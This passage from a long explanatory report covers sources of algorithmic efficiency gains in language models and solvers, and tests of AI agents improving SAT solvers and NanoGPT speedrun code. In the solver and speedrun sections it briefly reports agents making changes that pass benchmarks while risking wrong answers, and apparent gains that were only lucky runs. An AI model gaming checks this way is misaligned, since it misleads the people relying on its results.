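| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

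None of the changes to normalisation, the optimiser, position encodings or activation functions gave a twofold gain. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, and the optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters. Position encodings represent the order of the tokens, and activation functions are simple formulas that the network applies between its larger calculations.

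Estimates for the same component also differ between studies. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.44 for rotary encoding. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues estimated 1.7 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), while an earlier study by Stella Biderman and colleagues found 1.1 to 1.3. The benefit probably depends on the length of the text the model processes at once, and Gundlach and colleagues used short passages of 128 tokens.

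The gains are smaller still when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

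Almost all of the second discrepancy comes from the first. The predicted gain from moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is 21.7 / 3.55, or 6.1, and the measured gain is 7.9 / 1.33, or 5.9. So the switch of architecture helped about as much as expected, while the four later refinements helped less than expected.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. By contrast, removing CPLEX's cutting planes one type at a time understated their combined effect.

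The 1.33 is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7 instead. By that comparison, the gain over the LSTM is 5.9 rather than 7.9. Both combined gains are still lower than the products of the separate gains.

Other improvements are hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier research. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 1.6 for better ways to divide text into tokens, and up to 3 for better data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, and the 22,000 figure is 290 times as large.

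### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with scale

To see whether larger models could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each design reached with compute $C$:

$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. $A$ is a constant, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

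The small difference in exponents has a large effect. To halve the avoidable part of the loss, a Transformer needs $2^{1/0.093}$, or about 1,700, times as much compute. An LSTM needs $2^{1/0.067}$, or about 31,000, times as much. Each halving therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. The experiments show the start of this trend, with the advantage growing from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

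The fitted curves give a gain of about 77 at the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 60. Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested that the benefit of moving from LSTMs to Transformers might grow with scale, and they estimated it at 20 to 50 for training runs of about $10^{19}$ FLOPs.

The later refinements hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for the Retro Transformer, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements' combined gain as constant. If the small difference in exponents is real, that gain would roughly double between the size of their experiments and the budgets of 2023, still a minor change compared with the effect of the new architecture. SGD also had nearly the same exponent as AdamW, though training with it was less stable.

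The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so for a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

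According to the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, with a budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, typical of notable models in 2023, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. At this scale, the newer rule needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss. The two rules perform similarly at the small scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the difference grows on larger runs.

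### What makes up the 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to the 2023 budget and found a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360:

| Source | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with the older balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the total on a log scale. The last row includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, so the refinements from the ablation experiments together contribute a factor of only about 1.3.

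If the extrapolation is right, this is strong evidence that a few large changes mattered most. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than what those runs used, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check.

A small error in the exponents would change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, where the experiments began, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent and let the whole curve shift, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though the two large changes still accounted for most of it. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one.

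The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25 percent, but the LSTMs may not have had the best settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. In one check, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement through added compute alone would take about eight times as much. If other settings could help as much at large scales, the Transformer's measured advantage would shrink.

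Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, better tokenisation, an error in the exponents, or many small innovations that they didn't test. But if Whitfill is right that 22,000 is about ten times too high, the correct figure is about 2,200. There would then be no gap to explain, and 3,360 would itself be too high.

Counting FLOPs also misses some kinds of progress. FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs. Some changes with small measured gains, such as RMSNorm, make training more reliable. A technique that prevents a large training run from failing can be essential even if its compute-equivalent gain on a small model is close to 1.

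### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method we compare with. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increases the compute, by about 4.1-fold a year, as budgets for notable models have grown. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

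Both figures describe the same models, and the company invented nothing in those years. Measured progress of 63 percent a year therefore doesn't show that researchers are finding new methods, and that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues argue that forecasts that extend a steady trend in algorithmic efficiency should account for this.

It also means developers with small budgets have gained much less. For a training run of $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the whole improvement since 2012 might be only 20-fold, while Moore's law gives about 32-fold in ten years. A valuable method could also look useless in small experiments if its advantage appears only in larger runs.

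### Many small steps on a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Participants have set dozens of records since May 2024. Because the model size and target are fixed, growing budgets can't inflate the gains, and participants have to keep finding new improvements.

In an April 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified human and AI contributions to the speedrun. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of that entry, the third record, which introduced a new optimiser called Muon, was a breakthrough. But deep ideas still appeared much later. Record 58, for example, introduced Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention (the part of a Transformer that combines information from different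 tokens).

This looks more like a long series of improvements than a single jump. But the list of records leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much work each success took. The contest also measures time instead of FLOPs, so better use of the processors counts as progress. And a technique that helps a model of this size may not help one thousands of times larger.

### How much comes from better data?

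Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so they couldn't measure gains from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The data collections ran from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators used a trained classifier to select useful pages from a much larger part of the web.

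The study compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Their losses weren't directly comparable, because models trained on different text do better on different text. With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on a log scale.

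But the two gains don't seem to multiply. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, efficiency grew by only 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. However, effects that add in test points don't have to multiply in compute, since an extra point can take more compute at one score than at another. The shares of two thirds and one third are therefore rough.

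This result conflicts with that of Gundlach and colleagues less than it might appear to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the period from 2019 leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which accounts for most of the factor of 3,360. Patel and Han also searched for the best balance between model size and data in every combination, which removes any gain from Chinchilla scaling. Their factor of 3.7 for model recipes overlaps most with the earlier ablations, and in both studies the refinements to the Transformer give a modest total gain.

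The choice of years matters too. The Pile, one of the data collections, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, although The Pile is larger and more varied. It includes medical papers, computer code and patents, which may not help with simple questions in English. A test of programming or law might have given a very different ranking.

Patel and Han also suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for frontier models. Poor text wastes a larger share of a small model's capacity, whereas a large model can learn from almost everything and might have too little text to train on if filtering is strict. They point out that the main benefit of better model designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

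Existing datasets can yield only limited further gains, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. Patel and Han didn't test text written by AI models or paid experts, which could supply new material.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most progress in training efficiency might be progress in data quality, and that much of the measured gain might come from using a few scale-dependent methods with more compute. It estimates that efficiency has improved about 3-fold a year, but Patel and Han quote the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Because the total is so uncertain, precise figures for each part's share of it are not very meaningful.

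### The faster fall in loss in 2026

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining, the initial stage of training, has started to improve much faster. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Analysing 13 of these models for METR, Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

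According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models assigned the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

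The faster fall may not come from better algorithms, because OpenAI's figures combine the effects of methods, data and compute. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would help separate these effects. On the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, cutting the avoidable loss by 10 percent takes about three times as much compute, so a company that had put off larger training runs could produce a sudden drop just by scaling up.

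gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is roughly what happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its technical problems and released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of ordinary research. Several larger training runs followed within months. If so, the seven-fold acceleration is partly a matter of timing, much like the jump in CPLEX 6.5, and the rate should fall again once the backlog is gone. gw presents this as the explanation that other theories have to beat, not as an established fact.

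Some of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If one model uses longer tokens than another, each of its tokens is harder to predict, so the two models' average losses aren't directly comparable. OpenAI made that change with GPT-4o, though, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility of an artefact.

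Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with a much lower loss might then gain less than expected from longer reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis, and the research note presenting it had less review than METR's usual reports.

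### Gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss does not capture a large part of recent progress. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this happens after pretraining, so it does not affect the pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, but the two models differ little in pretraining loss.

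*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In a 2025 analysis, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. That is a bigger gain than any single refinement in the ablation experiments, but reasoning models also cost much more to run, and measures of training efficiency don't include that cost.

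Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two stages for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov estimated how quickly reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose at a fixed pretraining loss. They rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent, which suggests that around half of the progress came from outside pretraining. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code or web text, but Ivanov doesn't know whether it applies to the leading closed models.

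The timing of the recent speedup supports a large role for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was based on the WeirdML benchmark, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

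Several changes contributed to the gains from reinforcement learning, so calling it one large idea is too simple. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers also began to use more compute when running their models and to have them write out long chains of reasoning. Better pretraining contributed too. Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reinforce, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it began to work partly because better data had made the starting models good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves.

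## Can AI agents improve solvers and training code in small, tested steps?

AI agents can already speed up solvers and training code by proposing changes, testing them and keeping the ones that help. In the best-documented solver test, agents modified existing SAT solvers for less than $20,000. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents' results range from no real gain to most of what human contestants had achieved. But nearly all the successful changes tuned or recombined known methods, and people supplied the starting code, the benchmark and the correctness checks.

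An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, so it can propose and test changes many times over. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days.

### How agents rewrote a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system built mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, at least four of them based on Kissat, and ran for 70 cycles. Each cycle worked like this:

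1. A planning agent studied the code and the earlier results and proposed a change.
2. A coding agent edited the solver and compiled it.
3. The new version ran on 115 very easy formulas, to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It then ran on harder problems with known answers. A separate program checked every solution it found, and another checked every proof that no solution exists.
5. If it passed, it ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition. With 800 machines, this took about an hour and a half.
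6. If it beat the current best version, it replaced it. The agents also recorded what had gone wrong in failed attempts and added rules against repeating them.

Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents combined the strengths of the five starting solvers. By about cycle 50, the best version could beat the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 problems. Along the way, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 performed much worse than before.

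The language models cost $1,938. The tests took about 90,000 processor-hours, which Yu and colleagues value at $9,000 to $13,500. These figures don't include the time of the people who built and supervised the system.

### Did the gains hold on new problems?

The agents never saw the 2025 problems during development, so these are a fair test of whether the solvers had improved in general. The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. The competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and the runner-up solved 331. (Both did slightly better than in the official results because the researchers used different hardware.)

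A lead of 13 problems is fairly large for a SAT solver. The 2022 winner led the 2020 version of Kissat by fewer on problems that neither team had seen. SATLUTION's gain therefore didn't come only from tuning to the 2024 problems. But if Yu and colleagues used the 2025 results to pick their three solvers from dozens of versions, some of the lead would be luck.

The test may also have compared AI with a solver that was partly written by AI. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 competition winners human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, one of those winners, also used language models to optimise their code.

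### Which changes survived?

The agents kept clause learning and mostly changed how the solver makes choices within it. Several of the changes use a bandit method, which tries different options while the solver runs and increasingly favours those that have worked best. The main changes were:

- The solver could choose between several clauses to learn from one conflict, instead of always stopping at the first unique implication point. Computing the extra candidates took time, so the overall gain was modest until a bandit method decided when to do it.
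- A bandit method controlled how much effort to spend on vivification, which shortens clauses. More vivification helped with problems that have no solution, but it slowed the search for solutions to other problems.
- A tool called BreakID added constraints that rule out symmetrical copies of the same assignment.
- The lists of watched literals took up less memory.

These are useful changes, but the ideas behind them weren't new. BreakID came with one of the five starting solvers. Kissat-MAB had used a bandit method since 2021 to choose between two rules for guessing, and the agents extended the method to other parts of the solver.

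Nobody knows how much each change contributed. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of code, and Yu and colleagues say the changes are too entangled for a controlled ablation. Fleury and Kaufmann had the same difficulty with CaDiCaL, and having agents write the code seems to make it worse.

### How much did people supply?

People wrote the correctness checks, the benchmarking system and the initial rules, which included basic knowledge about SAT solving. In a trial without those rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some of the changes made the solver guess that a formula had a solution and stop early, which saves time but can give a wrong answer.

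People also had to choose what to reward. When the agents mainly tried to increase the number of problems solved, they improved most on problems without a solution. After cycle 33, they also received the competition's PAR-2 score and shifted towards finding solutions faster.

The agents often struggled when they ran without help, despite the word "autonomous" in the paper's title. People stepped in to handle wrong answers and memory errors, and in later cycles they directed the overall strategy while the agents wrote the code. Newer models may need less help, but this result is evidence of what people and agents can do together.

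### Other agent-written solvers

Earlier systems gave the language model much less freedom. In AutoSAT, by Sun and colleagues, the model rewrites a few heuristics inside a simplified CDCL solver. The resulting solver beat both MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 of 19 datasets, but beat both Kissat and its tuned versions on only 4. These gains came from fitting the solver to particular families of problems, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a general competition.

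Agents can now also write a competitive solver from scratch, at least for some problems. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes primo, a solver for logical formulas that contain linear inequalities. Agents wrote it in about a month, with roughly 1,000 recorded code changes. It solved more problems than OpenSMT, the winner of the relevant 2026 competition track, and had a better PAR-2 score. But the version of primo that won this comparison was apparently tuned, while OpenSMT ran with its default settings.

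That project mainly aimed to see how well agents can turn published methods into working code, so it doesn't test whether they can invent new ones. The researchers also can't rule out that the agents copied code from existing solvers, because they don't control what the language model saw in training.

It's hard to say how much AI-written code was in the 2026 SAT Competition. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* doesn't mention AI. Entrants must publish their source code, and a wrong answer leads to disqualification, however the solver was written. *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026* (Berg, 2026), which announced the related MaxSAT competition, requires entrants to explain where their solver came from, as far as is practical. That could make AI contributions easier to trace, although the announcement doesn't mention AI either.

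### Parts for mixed-integer solvers

Most of this work on mixed-integer programming replaces one component of a solver. A language model writes many versions of a rule, a program tests them on sample problems, and the model modifies the best ones.

*BiFE* (2026) uses this method to find rules for choosing which variable to branch on. On five of eight benchmarks, its rules led to shorter solving times than STRCMP, which uses a language model to design the rule for selecting cuts. The two systems change different parts of the solver and use different settings for the rest, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Each benchmark is also a family of similar problems, such as set covering or facility location, so a rule that works well on them might not shorten solving times for most of MIPLIB.

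Other systems work on larger parts of the process. *Evo-B&B* (2026) jointly develops rules for branching and for choosing the next subproblem, while *MILP-Evo* (2026) aims to automate the design of the solver. *FormuEvo* (2026) rewrites the user's model without changing the solver.

An agent can safely change a solver's branching rules, because a bad rule makes the solver slow but not wrong. Cuts are riskier, because a new inequality could remove the best solution. EvoCut, the system presented in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (2025), uses a language model to propose and refine such inequalities for particular types of problem, such as the travelling salesman problem.

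Testing on examples can't completely rule this out. In the workshop example, suppose an agent proposes the "cut" $y=0$, which means making no shelves. The best plan was 4 tables and no shelves, so the cut keeps that plan, closes the gap immediately, and would look excellent on a benchmark. But if the profit on a shelf rose from 4 to 9, the best plan would be 2 tables and 2 shelves, for a profit of 28, and a solver using this cut would report 20. An agent that writes cuts therefore needs to prove that they are valid, as Gomory did. Otherwise, the solver no longer guarantees its answers.

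Heuristics avoid this problem because it's easy to check whether a plan is possible. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tested agents on large scheduling problems, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. A solver written by agents improved on the best known schedules for all ten problems in one set, and two of its schedules were optimal. For a later run, people set the goal and chose the problems, then an agent worked on improving the solvers and reached optimal schedules for four of the ten. An independent program checked the best results.

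These are strong results on difficult problems, but the programs are specialised. They are more like the programs academics wrote for single problems before the late 1990s than like CPLEX or Gurobi.

### Early tests on training code

Agents were poor at improving training code until recently. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next record's gain. The best agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints describing the improvement.

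Agents are credited in the official history, alongside human co-authors, with four of the speedrun's 77 records as of March 2026. In its April analysis, METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate, and all were imported from elsewhere or adapted from existing work. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The resulting gain resembles the one from correcting the typo in CPLEX. METR doesn't know how many failed attempts came before each record.

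### Agents on the optimizer track

More recent tests use a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents work on this track for two weeks in the spring. The agents did about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

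But the agents could read the human contestants' latest submissions and relied on them heavily. One important component, an optimizer called Contra-Muon, came from a public submission that the Claude agent found only after people restarted the agent. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or stop an agent from spending too long on one method.

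A second test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), removed the agents' internet access. It covered 153 runs with 18 models. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best human result. Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, closing 54 percent.

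This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can make a long series of improvements to training code without help. Each record had to hold up on average over eight training runs. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so luck still affects the ranking, but Fable 5's lead was much larger.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones that the models could have learned about in training. The stronger models stood out because they tested more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after other parts of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Keeping only the changes that help by themselves would miss these pairs.

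### What does an agent's 1 percent cost?

In July 2026, METR ran a similar test on the original, timed speedrun. It gave agents using six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU costs, to improve a record of about 86 seconds from March. Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1 percent, based on interviews with two top contestants and a language model's estimates. At that rate, $10,000 of human labour would buy a speedup of about 4 percent.

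The estimated cost of the human work is very uncertain and leaves out most of the time spent on background reading and discussion. Experiments accounted for most of the agents' cost because the agents ran them inefficiently. These also weren't the best models now available. In Prime Intellect's August test, Opus 4.8 closed only 39 percent of the gap, less than half as much as Fable 5 did.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress but had only found lucky runs. This happens easily when an agent tries hundreds of variants. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 percent and an agent tests 650 useless changes once each, the best one will typically look almost 1 percent faster. METR found the problem by rerunning the supposedly improved versions at least 40 times each.

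Even the real gains weren't all useful. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were worth adding to the official code. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected a trick that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models.

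A search of this kind can also miss much larger gains. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) reported cutting the speedrun record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens. Many earlier records had improved the time by less than 2 percent.

None of these tests checked whether the agents' improvements work on much larger models. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from its speedrun would be useful in real training runs. Some speedrun ideas, such as the Muon optimizer, do carry over. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, but humans invented it.

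## How far does the solver record carry over to machine learning?

In both solvers and machine learning, gains depend on the scale of the problem and on the baseline, and multiplying the separate factors doesn't give the right total. The two fields are less alike in how developers find new improvements. Developers can fully test a change to a SAT solver for less than $100, while the value of a new training method may become clear only in runs that cost thousands or millions of dollars. Researchers have used solver speedups to estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own development, but each of those estimates relies on a single average growth rate.

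### Grace's survey of six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to learn about the future of AI from the history of other algorithms. It covers SAT solvers, game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (mainly MIP) and machine learning. Grace wanted evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving them further. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

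Across these fields, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. But MIP solvers doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers took roughly 10 percent less time each year, doubling in speed only every six or seven years.

The MIP figure comes from Bixby's chained speedups for CPLEX. Comparing the same versions directly gives a doubling about every 2.6 years, so much of the contrast with SAT depends on how we treat problems the old versions couldn't finish.

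For SAT, Grace compared the best times on problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems, the time fell by 19 percent a year, more than the 5 to 15 percent in Grace's own summary. Times improved by 9 percent a year on problems that had taken less than a second and by 24 percent on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Grace grouped the problems by their time in the earlier competition, so some of that difference probably comes from unlucky runs in the first year. On the other hand, the averages leave out problems that solvers could finish in only one of the two years.

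Grace's evidence on machine learning now looks out of date. It showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis said that vision and language software often levelled off well below human ability. AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of the survey, notes that machine learning then progressed faster. Machine learning's own record was a poor guide to its next few years, which is a good reason to be cautious about using solvers to forecast its progress.

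### Returns to research effort

A rate of progress is hard to interpret without knowing how much work produced it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, relate the two with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $I$ is the research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is less than 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's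 work.

The returns to research effort are $r=\lambda/\beta$. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if $I^\lambda$ grows as fast as $A^\beta$, which means efficiency grows in proportion to $I^r$. With $r=2$, each doubling of effort eventually makes the software four times as efficient. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

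Whether $r$ is larger than 1 becomes important if AI systems do all the research. With a fixed number of computers, making AI software twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers, so $I$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is larger than 1.

For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=\tfrac12$, $r$ is 2 and each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. According to the formula, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$, $r$ is ½ and successive doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

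Solvers have no such feedback loop, because a faster SAT solver doesn't write the next version. Their history can only help us guess what $r$ might be for other software.

### Estimates for solvers

Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for four fields, using one average rate of progress for each. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median $r$ | 90% interval |
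|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |

SAT is the only field whose whole interval lies above 1. (Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, describes all four results as not statistically significant, which doesn't match the SAT interval.) Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers but has a lower $r$, because effort also grew much faster. The paper's figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 9 percent a year in SAT and almost doubled every year in computer vision.

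The SAT estimate is poorly supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the abstract of Fichte and colleagues' 2020 paper, which concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Over 21 years, that doubling time implies a software speedup of about 1,450 times. But Fichte and colleagues counted solved problems and never measured a speedup, and a rough guess from their contest is only about 20 times.

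The simplest estimate of $r$ divides the two growth rates. If we keep the growth in authors the same and change only the speedup, the SAT result varies widely:

| Assumed progress in SAT solvers | Simple estimate of $r$ |
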